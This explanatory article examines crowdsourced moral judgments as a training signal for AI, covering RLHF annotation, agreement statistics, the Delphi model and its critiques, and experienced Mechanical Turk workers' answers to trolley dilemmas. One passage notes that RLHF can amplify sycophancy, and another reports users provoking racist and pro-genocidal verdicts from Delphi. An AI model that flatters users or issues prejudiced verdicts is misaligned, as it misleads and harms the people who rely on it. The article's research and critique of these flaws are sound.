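# Reliability of crowdsourced moral judgments as a signal for aligning AI

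## How a crowdworker's moral judgment becomes a training signal

Developers of AI systems pay people online to judge what is right, wrong, harmful or fair, and use the answers to train and test their models. This is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Developers buy these judgments in large numbers because much of the behavior they want from a model is hard to define formally. Nobody has written a rule that separates a cruel remark from a joke, or a useful answer about household poisons from a dangerous one, yet most people can judge a particular case in seconds.

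Many of the people who provide moral judgments are *crowdworkers*, who are paid per task to answer surveys or label data on an online platform. Some companies also use contractors. An *annotator* is anyone, crowdworker or contractor, whose judgment becomes a label for training or testing a model.

Crowdworkers' judgments shape a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), divides RLHF into three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a model, already trained on a very large body of writing to continue text, on examples of good answers. Second, annotators compare several answers to the same prompt. Their choices, known as preference data, are used to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score that predicts how people will choose. Third, the developer adjusts the main model so that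 its answers score higher, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. Production teams repeat this process many times, with new labels and new reward models.

### Recruiting, screening and asking

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built an early chat assistant this way, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers evaluated those 20 by spot-checking what they wrote in the conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They didn't drop anyone for giving unusual labels. When they later compared their own choices with the workers' on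 about 320 examples, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

More recent screening can be just as light. *SHARD* (2026), a method for training models to respond safely and helpfully, used three Mechanical Turk workers to judge each pair of responses. The work was open to anyone from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand with at least 5,000 approved tasks.

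Workers are then given one of three kinds of task, the simplest of which is rating an act. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), workers wrote 292,000 short rules of conduct, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". For each rule, a worker identified the action and rated it from very bad to very good, which the researchers coded from −2 to 2. Workers also estimated how many people would share the judgment and assessed whether the act was legal.

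In a second form, the worker chooses between options in a dilemma. In the experiments of *Indecision Modeling* (2020), two patients need a kidney but only one kidney is available. The participant learns each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents, then decides who should receive the kidney. Neither option is harmless, so the answer is evidence of how the participant weighs one consideration against another.

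In the method closest to chatbot training, workers judge which of two model responses is more harmful. In Bai and colleagues' study, workers tried to provoke harmful responses from the assistant, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more harmful one. The reward model learned to score the other one higher. The instructions left "harmful" largely undefined because the researchers wanted the workers' own intuitions.

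A comparison can hide how strongly a person feels, and on a rating scale one annotator's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3. The layout of the task also affects the labels. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, describes an experiment that presented the same labelling task in five designs. Depending on the design, the share of items labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share labelled hate speech from 27% to 34%.

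### From many answers to one score

Machine-learning teams usually collect about three labels per item, according to Eckman and colleagues. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues note in *Label from Somewhere* (2026) that when labels disagree, developers typically take the majority, average the answers or defer to an expert. A two-to-one vote can enter the dataset as "wrong" or as "67% wrong", and only the second preserves the disagreement. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker marked the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally.

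The reward model turns these records into scores, usually by the Bradley–Terry rule. Call the difference between the scores of two responses Δ. The rule says that the share *p* of people who prefer the first response is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), which is the same as Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An even split gives a score gap of 0, a 75% preference gives 1.10, and a 90% preference gives 2.20. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Few pairs collect enough labels to measure the share directly, so the reward model estimates it from annotators' choices in similar cases. Bai and colleagues checked these estimates against comparisons held back from training. A model trained only on helpfulness data predicted workers' choices correctly at very nearly the rates its score gaps implied, while one trained on both helpfulness and harm data was slightly under-confident.

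That result means the score fits the workers' choices well, but it does not establish whether those choices were the right thing to fit.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) treats a label as a measurement, like a thermometer reading or a survey answer, and describes it using terms from survey research. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. In classical test theory, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences rather than error. If real differences contribute three units of variance and error contributes one, reliability is 0.75. *Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture.

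An annotator's labels can be consistent without measuring what the developer intended. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer also had emotional support in mind. That person's labels would be perfectly consistent, but they would measure only how informative a response is.

Validity also depends on what role annotators play, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely settle this. Annotators may be extending the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for, giving evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or exercising some authority to decide on the public's behalf. A pool of annotators that looks nothing like the public undermines the whole exercise in the third role but is not a defect in the first.

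Since most moral questions come without an answer key, researchers often fall back on *inter-annotator agreement*, how often different annotators give the same label. Raw agreement flatters, because people agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 acts. Both call 45 of them wrong, both call 30 acceptable, and they split on the other 25, so they agree on 75%. The first annotator said "wrong" 60 times and the second 55 times. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "wrong" on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of the acts and both say "acceptable" on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, for a total of 51% agreement by chance. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49. The correction matters most when one answer dominates. Two people who each click "acceptable"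 on a random 90% of acts will agree 82% of the time, but their expected kappa is zero.

By this standard, agreement in alignment data is modest. The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 if both sides chose the first and second response equally often. *SHARD* reports 0.48 among its three workers on which response was more helpful.

The rate at which workers agree isn't enough to judge the quality of their work. If the public splits 60 to 40 on an act, two careful people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time, while two workers who always click the first button will agree every time.

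### Three ways the answers go astray

*Non-naivety* is a participant's prior exposure to the same or similar tasks, which may change their answers. *Inattention* means answering without reading or thinking enough for the answer to reflect the question. *Demographic skew* is a difference in make-up between the people who answer and the population they are meant to represent. Eckman and colleagues describe crowdworkers as younger and better educated than the public, with lower incomes.

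These problems interact. *SHARD*'s threshold of 5,000 approved tasks probably keeps out many careless workers, but it also means that everyone who remains is highly experienced. Bai and colleagues suspected that experience had affected their own data. They had discouraged repetition, and thought that workers who had done the task many times might have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

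For a training signal, the most important property of the resulting error is whether it is random or systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines the two in the usual way. Random error varies unpredictably from item to item, whereas systematic error consistently pushes labels in one direction.

### What each kind of error does to the reward

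A prompt might describe an act, with one response saying that it is wrong and the other that it is acceptable. Each worker prefers the response that matches their own verdict. If 60% of people judge the act wrong, the response that condemns it should score higher by ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41.

If a fifth of the workers answer at random and the rest still split 60 to 40, the recorded share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also model carelessness as a coin flip in *How Humans Help LLMs*. The condemning response still leads, but the gap shrinks by about a fifth, to 0.32. The loss is greater where more people agree. A 90% majority would fall to 82%, and its gap from 2.20 to 1.52. The one-fifth figure is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, though carelessness may not account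 for all of that noise.

If the same fifth always clicks "acceptable", perhaps because that button comes first, the majority flips. The recorded share is then 0.8 × 60% = 48%, and the gap is −0.08.

A skewed pool of annotators can have the same effect without any carelessness. Suppose the public consists of two equal groups, and 70% of the first and 40% of the second judge the act wrong. An even mix of annotators would record 55%, but a pool with only a fifth of its members from the first group would record 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. An attention check would not detect the skew, because every worker read the question and answered honestly.

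| Who answers | Share recorded as "wrong" | Reward gap | Chance that two or more of three labels say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive workers, 60% judge the act wrong | 60% | 0.41 | 65% |
| The same, but a fifth answer at random | 58% | 0.32 | 62% |
| The same, but a fifth always click "acceptable" | 48% | −0.08 | 47% |
| Two groups (70% and 40%) in an even mix | 55% | 0.20 | 57% |
| The same groups, with a fifth from the first | 46% | −0.16 | 44% |

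As the last column shows, even with perfect attention, the majority of three labels misses the public's verdict on this act about a third of the time. More labels fix this, even in the pool that contains coin-flippers. That pool yields a condemning majority about 94 times in 100 with 100 labels, and practically always with 10,000. Its share of condemning labels stays around 58% instead of returning to 60%, but the verdict is right. In the pool where a fifth always click "acceptable", more labels make the wrong verdict more likely. A sample of 100 from that pool still matches the public's verdict about three times in ten, by luck, but a sample of 10,000 almost never does.

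Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show that if a fraction *f* of the labels comes from people whose answers lean by an amount δ, the recorded share is p + fδ, where p is the share without the lean. The formula doesn't include the number of labels, so collecting more of them doesn't reduce the bias. They are concerned about annotators worn down by distressing material. That effect is still a hypothesis, but the formula holds for any lean, including one caused by non-naivety. If half the pool has met a dilemma before, and familiarity makes those people ten percentage points less likely to condemn the act, the recorded share who condemn it falls from 60% to 55%.

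Workers who share a vendor, a schedule and a set of instructions may make similar random errors, and each label then adds less information than it would if their errors were independent. With clusters of 200 workers and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 workers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

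The last stage of training can then magnify whatever preferences the reward model has learned. Ideally, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If λ is 0.1, again for illustration, and the model began by giving both responses equally often, then with fully attentive workers it ends up giving the condemning response about 58 times as often as the other. If a fifth of the workers choose at random, the ratio is 25. If a fifth always click "acceptable", the model gives the excusing response 2.2 times as often as the condemning one. Real training stops short of this ideal, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same general point, that optimisation can enlarge errors that look minor in the reward model.

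Some annotators prefer answers that endorse the view in the prompt over answers that are true, which is a known case of directional error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this bias mathematically for an idealised reward model that fits the whole population's preferences, so a shortage of labels has no effect. In this model, the direction in which the learned reward shifts depends only on the sign of the annotators' bias.

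### Signals that now stand beside human labels

Human judgments are no longer the only source of the training signal. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that explains the values the company wants the model to have and why. Claude uses it to produce training material for later models, including rankings of possible responses, which previously came from human annotators. Anthropic reports that it has also experimented with training on model-written documents, including fictional stories and discussions of who Claude is.

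Crowdworkers still take part in the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes post-training aimed at the constitution's values. A separate section lists the tasks of crowdworkers hired through data platforms: "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

AI feedback is cheap to scale, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that it may carry over the biases of the model that judges. Developers usually check for this by comparing the AI judge with people, so crowdworkers also serve as the standard for testing their replacement. *SHARD* made this comparison for Google's Gemma 4 31B on 50 prompts. On helpfulness, the model matched the majority of the three workers in 76% of cases. Because agreement among the workers had a kappa of only 0.48, it is hard to know how much of the remaining 24% reflects errors by the model.

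## Delphi, a model trained on crowdworkers' moral verdicts

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi online in October 2021. Its builders trained it to predict crowdworkers' moral verdicts directly, whereas RLHF uses crowdworkers' judgments to train a reward model, which is then used to train the assistant. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of killing a bear. Delphi's output was "It's wrong" for killing a bear, "It's okay" for killing one to save a child, and "It's wrong" for killing one to please a child. The public sent the demo more than four million queries.

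Delphi's developers started from UNICORN, a model for commonsense questions based on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. They trained UNICORN further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations.

### One answer, several training examples

The Norm Bank combines existing datasets from other projects. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, lists how much each dataset contributed.

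| Source | What the annotators did | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Wrote short rules of conduct and rated the acts in them | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Wrote seven-sentence stories containing a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Labelled social media posts for offensiveness, intent and target | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Labelled short, clear-cut scenarios as right or wrong | 21,000 |

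A fifth dataset, SCRUPLES, in which workers picked the less ethical of two acts, supplied a comparison mode that the public demo later dropped.

Almost nine-tenths of the Norm Bank, 1.5 million items, comes from only 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101, which the researchers expanded using templates. From the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", they made one statement for the model to agree with and a negated one ("it is rude to protect...") for it to reject. They also turned acts into questions, added background details, and varied the punctuation and capital letters. This is a sensible way to teach a model that wording shouldn't change the answer, but it adds no new opinions. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that most of the 292,000 rules had a single annotator. A typical item in the Norm Bank is therefore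 one of about five versions of one person's answer, and if that person misread the question, the templates repeated the mistake.

### What 92.8% accuracy measures

Delphi's headline accuracy is 92.8%. Jiang and colleagues measured it on 1,000 random examples that the model had not seen in training. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of Delphi's written verdicts was plausible, and the majority decided. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with worked examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any.

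"Plausible" is a lenient standard, because a fair-minded worker could accept both "It's okay" and "It's wrong" on a question that divides people. Elsewhere, the article describes the 92.8% as a match with labels that workers had already given, which would be a stricter test, but its chart of the main results attributes the comparison to human evaluation of the 1,000 examples.

The majority vote makes the standard even more lenient. If about 84% of workers had found each verdict plausible, and they judged independently, at least two out of three would have approved about 92.8% of the time. A verdict approved by two of the three workers also counts the same as one approved by all three.

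Most of the test seems to have been easy. When the team trained the model on a thousandth of the Norm Bank, its accuracy (scored automatically this time) was 86.9%, compared with 93.2% when they used all the data. The researchers also offered a two-way version of the automatic scoring for everyday situations, which merged "good" with "up to the individual" because the labels didn't separate the two cleanly. A model can do well on that version by recognising what people plainly condemn.

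### Keeping only the items on which workers agree

Majority voting hides disagreement about an item, while filtering for agreement removes the item from the dataset. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS, they kept only the scenarios on which workers agreed. This is reasonable for testing whether a model knows what nearly everyone accepts, since a contested item has no agreed answer to score against. But it is a mistake to read the resulting accuracy as a measure of moral judgment in general.

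In a hypothetical set of 1,000 acts, 95% of people would give the same verdict on 700, and people would split 60 to 40 on the other 300. In each group, the majority condemns half of the acts and accepts half. Five workers label every act, and the organiser keeps only those on which all five agree. The probability that all five agree is 0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵, or 77%, for a clear act and 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or 9%, for a contested one.

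| | All 1,000 acts | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clear acts | 700 | 542 |
| Contested acts | 300 | 26 |
| Agreement between two new workers | 79% | 89% |
| Their expected kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Score of a model that knows the clear acts and flips a coin on the rest | 85% | 98% |

Kappa has risen from 0.58 to 0.77, although the workers have not become more careful. The original five workers agree perfectly on the surviving acts because only acts they all agreed on were kept. The model in the last row scores 98% despite having no ability on contested questions.

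The filter helps against inattention, because five people clicking at random rarely all choose the same wrong answer to a clear question. It doesn't help against demographic skew and may make it worse. If 95% of the pool would condemn an act that only half of the public condemns, there is a 77% chance that all five annotators will condemn it and the act will enter the dataset as an unambiguous case.

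Jiang and colleagues used a better design for a later test set of difficult queries from the public demo. Five annotators judged each query, and the researchers kept the items on which the five disagreed and reported accuracy on them separately. But the answer counted as correct was again the one the majority chose, which could mean only three of the five annotators.

### Who gave the verdicts

Because the Norm Bank reuses other people's datasets, the Delphi team had no access to the original annotators. For the journal article, they gathered the demographic details published in the source papers and concluded that the judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They didn't ask the workers who scored Delphi's outputs for their age, gender or other demographic details, because they considered comparing groups of annotators outside the scope of the study.

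The released version of Social Chemistry 101, the largest source, contains no annotator demographics, so Galarnyk and colleagues requested them from its creators. They received details for the 100 workers who labelled a special subset of 400 rules, with 50 workers labelling each rule. All lived in the United States. Eighty-three were White, two gave their race as Black alone, 62 had a bachelor's degree, 64 were under 40 and 11 were 50 or older.

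That subset also shows how far the workers agreed. Workers estimated what portion of people would probably agree with each rule, choosing from five options that ran from under 1% to over 90%. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many annotators, was −0.032, where 0 is the level expected by chance. This suggests that one worker's guess is a very poor guide to which rules have wide support, and most of the 292,000 rules have only one worker's guess. It doesn't mean the workers disagreed about right and wrong, since they were guessing what other people think. Alpha can also fall near zero when almost every rule attracts the same mix of answers.

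### Objections and replies

Within weeks of Delphi's release, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) responded with *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They noted that the Delphi paper used the word "diverse" 16 times, and they tried to establish what was diverse. The topics were diverse in the sense that the data came from five collections, but Talat and colleagues found no evidence that the workers were. The Delphi team hadn't published its workers' demographics, and there was no sign that it had asked them about their moral attitudes. Where the source datasets described their annotators, most were white North Americans. Talat and colleagues added that even a demographically mixed pool would be only an imperfect sign of mixed moral views.

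The situations are also skewed. All five datasets took at least some of their material from Reddit, and three relied heavily on one forum, "Am I the Asshole", where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the public, so even a perfectly representative panel of workers would have been answering the questions that this group tends to raise.

The published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), leaves out the discussion of diversity and emphasizes two other objections. The first is that the verdicts lack context. An entry such as "stealing money if you are bored" doesn't specify the thief, the victim or the circumstances, so workers have to imagine them and may be judging different acts. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas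 differently in virtual reality than on paper. The second objection is that some verdicts aren't moral ones. For example, Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is medical advice.

Their other objection is to inferring what is right from what most people think. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average comes out close because the ox has a weight. They argue that a moral question has no such independent answer to converge on, and that a majority can be wrong. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views of Roma. A model that outputs "It's okay" is issuing a norm, whatever its makers call it. If so, diversity in the data can't solve the problem, because conflicting verdicts are useful for describing a population but contradict each other as instructions.

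Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive: it predicts judgments, and they don't necessarily endorse the ones in the Norm Bank. They borrow the method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find the patterns in people's moral sense by collecting their verdicts on many cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to overrule those patterns, and Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi only finds the patterns. They defend including manners alongside morals by citing psychologists who see no coherent line between the two, though this doesn't explain the soy milk example. They concede that the workers were a narrow slice of the population, but cite the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Other philosophers dispute this, but if Knobe's finding holds for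 the kinds of act in the Norm Bank, the skewed pool of workers does limited damage.

The descriptive defence holds for some uses of the model and fails for others. Delphi's output could have resembled an opinion poll rather than a moral instruction if it had named a population and a percentage, but a verdict like "It's wrong" includes neither. The journal article partly fixes this by describing Delphi as a system that predicts the judgments of US participants. But it also reports using Delphi to pick the more virtuous sentences for a story-writing model, and in a separate project some of the same researchers used it to steer agents in a text game away from harmful actions. In those applications the crowd's verdict determines what a machine does, so the objection from Talat and colleagues applies in full.

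### What the team changed

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors found it fairly easy to provoke racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi. The first changes were to the website, which had a disclaimer within days and soon afterwards required users to accept terms before asking anything.

The team then trained a second model, Delphi+, on 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about gender, race or other identities. At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. To measure the effect, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error whenever a model disagreed with a statement. Delphi's error rate was 1.3% overall and 6.07%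 on statements about economic groups, such as rich, poor or homeless people. Delphi+ had an overall error rate of 0.7%.

They also built a hybrid that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The hybrid gained 3.7 percentage points on the difficult demo queries and lost 2.0 on the Norm Bank. Because the hybrid sometimes overrides the crowd's judgments, some loss is to be expected when the crowd's labels are the standard.

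### Tracing errors back to the workers

The human rights test revealed bias that the 92.8% figure could not, because the test's correct answers came from a principle rather than from more crowdworkers. Workers who share a prejudice with the people who wrote the training data will find a prejudiced verdict plausible. The test still can't show whether the bias came from the annotators, the Reddit posts or the text T5 was trained on beforehand.

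Demographic skew is the only one of the three distortions visible in the Delphi records, and they show only that the pool of workers was narrow. Some of the model's outputs are consistent with this, such as "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find it offensive. To measure how far the skew changed a particular verdict, a researcher would need answers to the same item from people in different groups. The 400-rule subset allows such comparisons for the question about other people's agreement, but with two Black workers and 11 people over 50, the most important ones would rest on a handful of answers.

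When a rule has only one annotator, inattention is nearly impossible to detect because a careless answer looks just like an unusual opinion. Attention checks can flag the worker, but they can't recover what that worker would have answered after reading properly. In the scoring stage, carelessness may have inflated Delphi's measured accuracy, since anyone who clicked "plausible" without reading raised it. Similarly, a hurried annotator correcting answers for Delphi+ could leave the existing answer in place. In both tasks, such errors would systematically favor Delphi's answer.

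Annotators' prior experience with similar tasks, or non-naivety, is the least documented factor. Social Chemistry 101 includes an anonymous identifier for each annotator, so readers can count how many rules one person labelled. The Delphi papers do not report how many moral questionnaires, trolley problems or labelling jobs that person had already completed for someone else.

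## Mechanical Turk workers who had taken the experiments before

Psychologists have studied crowdworkers' previous exposure to experiments more closely than AI developers have, because many psychology experiments assume that participants are seeing the material for the first time. In 2014, a group of psychologists pooled the records of 132 academic studies on Mechanical Turk, which covered 16,408 tasks completed by 7,498 workers. The most active 10% of workers supplied 41% of the answers, and the most active 1% supplied 11%. In a follow-up survey, many workers remembered taking part in common experiments, including trolley problems, and the busiest workers were the most likely to remember them.

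*Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) later found the work divided more unevenly, using the records of TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk. About 85,000 US workers were active each year, and the busiest 5.7% of them, fewer than 5,000 people, completed 42.2% of the tasks. Yet more than half of each year's workers were new to the platform.

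Researchers exclude some of these newcomers by requiring 100 approved tasks, but removing the requirement doesn't bring them in. When Robinson and colleagues opened a study to everyone, 63% of participants had already completed at least 5,000 tasks. Experienced workers spend more time on the site and may use software to claim attractive tasks first. *SHARD* requires 5,000 approved tasks, which limits the work to about a ninth of the workforce, by TurkPrime's figures.

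In the same project, 64% of workers who met the usual requirements said they had seen the trolley dilemma before, compared with 14% of workers with fewer than 50 completed tasks. *Online panels in social science research* (Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) compared Mechanical Turk with Prime Panels, a service that recruits from market-research panels. In that study, 61% of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the dilemma, compared with 11% of the Prime Panels participants who passed a short vocabulary screen.

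### The same experiments, run twice

*Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence on the effects of earlier exposure, because the researchers knew exactly what each participant had seen. They went back to people who had completed 12 experimental tasks for Many Labs, a large replication project, and had them repeat the tasks a few days, a week or a month later. Some participants saw the same version of each experiment as before, and others switched to the other version.

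The researchers measured each effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average answers to the two versions divided by the spread of individual answers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, the average *d* fell 23%, from 0.82 to 0.63. The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows with 1/*d*², so detecting the smaller effect equally reliably would take about 70% more people. The fall was largest among people who switched versions. These people may have remembered the first version and adjusted their answer to the second, but the researchers had no direct evidence of the cause. Other explanations the researchers mentioned were practice, extra thought and a motive to perform in a certain way.

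Asking people whether they have seen a task before is a poor substitute for such records. In *Brain power* (Boyes, 2016), a summary of the experiment, the researchers warn that self-reports miss some repeat participants, including some whose behavior changed a great deal.

Other effects survive repetition. Psychologists ran nine well-known experiments on perception, memory and language twice with the same Mechanical Turk workers, three or four days apart, and none of the effects shrank. Workers cannot easily see the purpose of those tasks, and each person's responses are compared with their own responses in other conditions, so they learn little from having done one before. In the 2019 comparison, Chandler and colleagues also found no sign that prior exposure weakened the "Asian disease" effect, in which people's choices depend on whether a public health programme is described in lives saved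 or in deaths.

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a short puzzle test. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 is the tempting answer. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) summarises Bialek and Pennycook's analysis of six studies with about 2,500 participants. Mechanical Turk workers who had seen the test before averaged 1.70 out of 3, against 1.20 for those who hadn't, but their scores correlated with other measures about as well as newcomers' scores did.

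Bialek and Pennycook concluded that psychologists could keep using the test. That is fair for ranking people, since the ranking can stay largely intact when most people's scores rise. But a researcher who used the same data to estimate how many people can solve the puzzle would get a figure that is much too high.

### A smaller effect and a different verdict

An experimenter usually cares about the difference between answers to two versions of a question, while a training label records the verdict on only one version. If the two sets of answers move towards each other by the same amount, the difference shrinks but their average stays the same. If both sets rise by the same amount, the difference is unchanged even though every label has shifted.

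Robinson and colleagues' data come close to both patterns. They gave the trolley dilemma and the disease problem to a standard sample and to workers who had completed fewer than 50 tasks. In one version of the trolley dilemma, the participant can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a bystander in front of the trolley. The disease problem offers a choice between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble.

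| | Standard sample | Inexperienced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Would divert the trolley | 74.0% | 92.2% |
| Would push the bystander | 25.6% | 18.7% |
| *Difference between versions* | *48.4 points* | *73.5 points* |
| *Average of the two versions* | *49.8%* | *55.5%* |
| Choose the certain programme, described in lives saved | 77.2% | 60.9% |
| Choose the certain programme, described in deaths | 48.1% | 29.5% |
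| *Difference between versions* | *29.1 points* | *31.4 points* |
| *Average of the two versions* | *62.7%* | *45.2%* |

In the trolley dilemma, the difference between versions is 25 points smaller in the standard sample, but the average is only about 6 points lower. A model learns from each item separately, so developers can't rely on the similar averages. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 92.2% preference for diverting the trolley gives a reward gap of 2.47, while a 74.0% preference gives 1.05. In the disease problem, the standard sample chose the certain programme 16 to 19 points more often in each version. Checking only the size of the effect would miss this, because the effect is nearly the same size in both samples.

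These figures don't establish that exposure caused the shifts, because the researchers recruited two different groups, and the inexperienced one had more Christians and fewer Democrats. In the disease problem, exposure can hardly be the main cause. Only 32% of the standard sample had seen the problem, against 2% of the inexperienced one, so exposure would have to change a person's chance of choosing the programme with the certain outcome by 58 percentage points to explain the whole gap in the averages. Experienced workers evidently differ from inexperienced ones in other ways too, so it is hard to separate the effects of prior exposure from those of demographics.

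For the trolley dilemma, exposure is a more plausible cause. In the 2019 comparison by Chandler and colleagues, prior exposure was associated with a smaller trolley effect, even after they controlled for age, education, marital status and race. Their percentages also allow a rough estimate of the change in the verdict itself. Of the Mechanical Turk workers who said they had never seen the dilemma, 85.5% would divert the trolley, compared with 78.2% of all the workers. If random assignment split both groups evenly between the two versions, about 74% of the workers who had seen it would divert. In the formula p + fδ, the share of workers who had seen the dilemma (f) is 61% and the difference in their verdicts (δ) is about −12 points, so the recorded share was 78% instead of 86%.

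In both projects, experienced workers were less willing to divert the trolley. Robinson and colleagues found a gap of 18 points in their first study and 9 points when they repeated it about a year later. With about 150 people in each sample, a 9-point gap could be due to chance. Experienced workers were slightly more willing to push the bystander in one project and slightly less willing in the other, but chance could also explain these differences.

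### The case judged just before

Experiments on question order give cleaner evidence that exposure can change moral judgments, because researchers randomly assign the order. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, gave 50 people five versions of the trolley dilemma. Half started with the standard case, in which someone diverts a train, and ended with the one in which someone pushes a bystander. The other half saw the cases in reverse order. After each case, participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the person should act.

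The standard case averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, and the share of participants who disagreed with diverting the train rose from a minority of 32% to a majority of 68%. The pushing case averaged 2.16 in both orders. Earlier experiments that Wiegmann and colleagues reviewed showed a milder form of the same asymmetry. In one, approval of diverting the trolley fell from 94% to 78% when the pushing case came first, while approval of pushing hardly changed.

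One possible explanation is that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who rejects pushing may settle on a rule such as "You must not kill an innocent person" and then find that it also forbids diverting the train. Strong emotion about the pushing case could explain why people don't change their verdict on it. The experiment wasn't designed to decide between these explanations.

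The asymmetry matters for labelling because shuffling the questions doesn't remove it. With half the participants in each order, the standard case would average 3.38, just on the disapproving side of the midpoint, although people approved of it when they judged it first. Shuffling would cancel the effect only if approved cases pulled verdicts up as strongly as condemned cases pulled them down. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary annotation, because Wiegmann and colleagues deliberately arranged five cases so that each differed only slightly from the next, whereas a labelling queue may jump from medical advice to insults.

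*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether people who know a dilemma well still judge it differently depending on the previous question. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields, who rated cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They rated diverting a runaway boxcar 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing or dropping someone into the boxcar's path, which moved the average from the good side of the scale's neutral point to the bad side.

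The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other academics'. Philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem, had expertise in it or had held a stable opinion on it beforehand were no less affected. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were asked to consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was just as large for them.

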